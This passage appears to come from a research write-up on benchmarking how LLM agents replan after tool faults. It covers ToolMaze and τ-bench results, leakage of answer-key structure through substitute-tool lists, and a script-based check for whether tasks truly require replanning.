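The caution alone made no measurable difference, probably because the prompt already contained a similar one. The list added 11 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 20. In a separate comparison, a notice that named the broken rule did no better than a general caution, though the comparison could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points. The agents seem to have mainly needed help deciding what to do next.

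Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to measuring how much a leaked recovery path helps an agent. It does not settle the question, because the list only names possible tools, and the agent must still choose among them and work out the remaining steps.

Whether the list is itself a leak is debatable. It doesn't predict a fault, since it depends only on the tool the agent has just called, and a company could give its own agents a similar directory. But Panthi and Abdelfattah took the substitutes from ToolMaze's published groups of interchangeable tools, which the benchmark also uses to define its alternative routes, so the list reveals part of the answer key's structure. Scores with the list describe an agent that has a good directory of substitutes and aren't comparable with scores from agents that have to find substitutes themselves.

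The notices also sometimes did harm. In the main test, only the run without notices succeeded in seven of the 320 pairs, while only the run with them succeeded in 62. On tasks with no fault, agents completed 74 of 114 both with and without the program, though five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it.

### Faults that an agent can ignore

Panthi and Abdelfattah also corrupted order records in the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When the records showed an invalid order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed only 6 of 50 tasks without notices and 20 with them. When the payment totals didn't add up, it completed 35 of 50 with or without notices. Most of those tasks evidently did not depend on the wrong totals, so the agent could complete them without detecting the error.

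Such a fault tests replanning poorly, because an agent may score high only because it happened not to need the corrupted value. A high score can also hide real errors. In another experiment, the researchers ran ToolMaze tasks with faults modelled on published incidents, such as an error page that arrives in place of data. Without notices, the two DeepSeek models completed about two thirds of the tasks. But in 27 of the 122 runs where the researchers could trace the corrupted value, it appeared in a later call or in the final answer, and 17 of those 27 runs still passed.

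Before testing any model, evaluators can check whether a task requires replanning by running a script that follows the original plan, copies every value it receives and never reacts to a fault. If the script passes the disrupted version of the task, the task does not require replanning, and a success on it should not count as a recovery.
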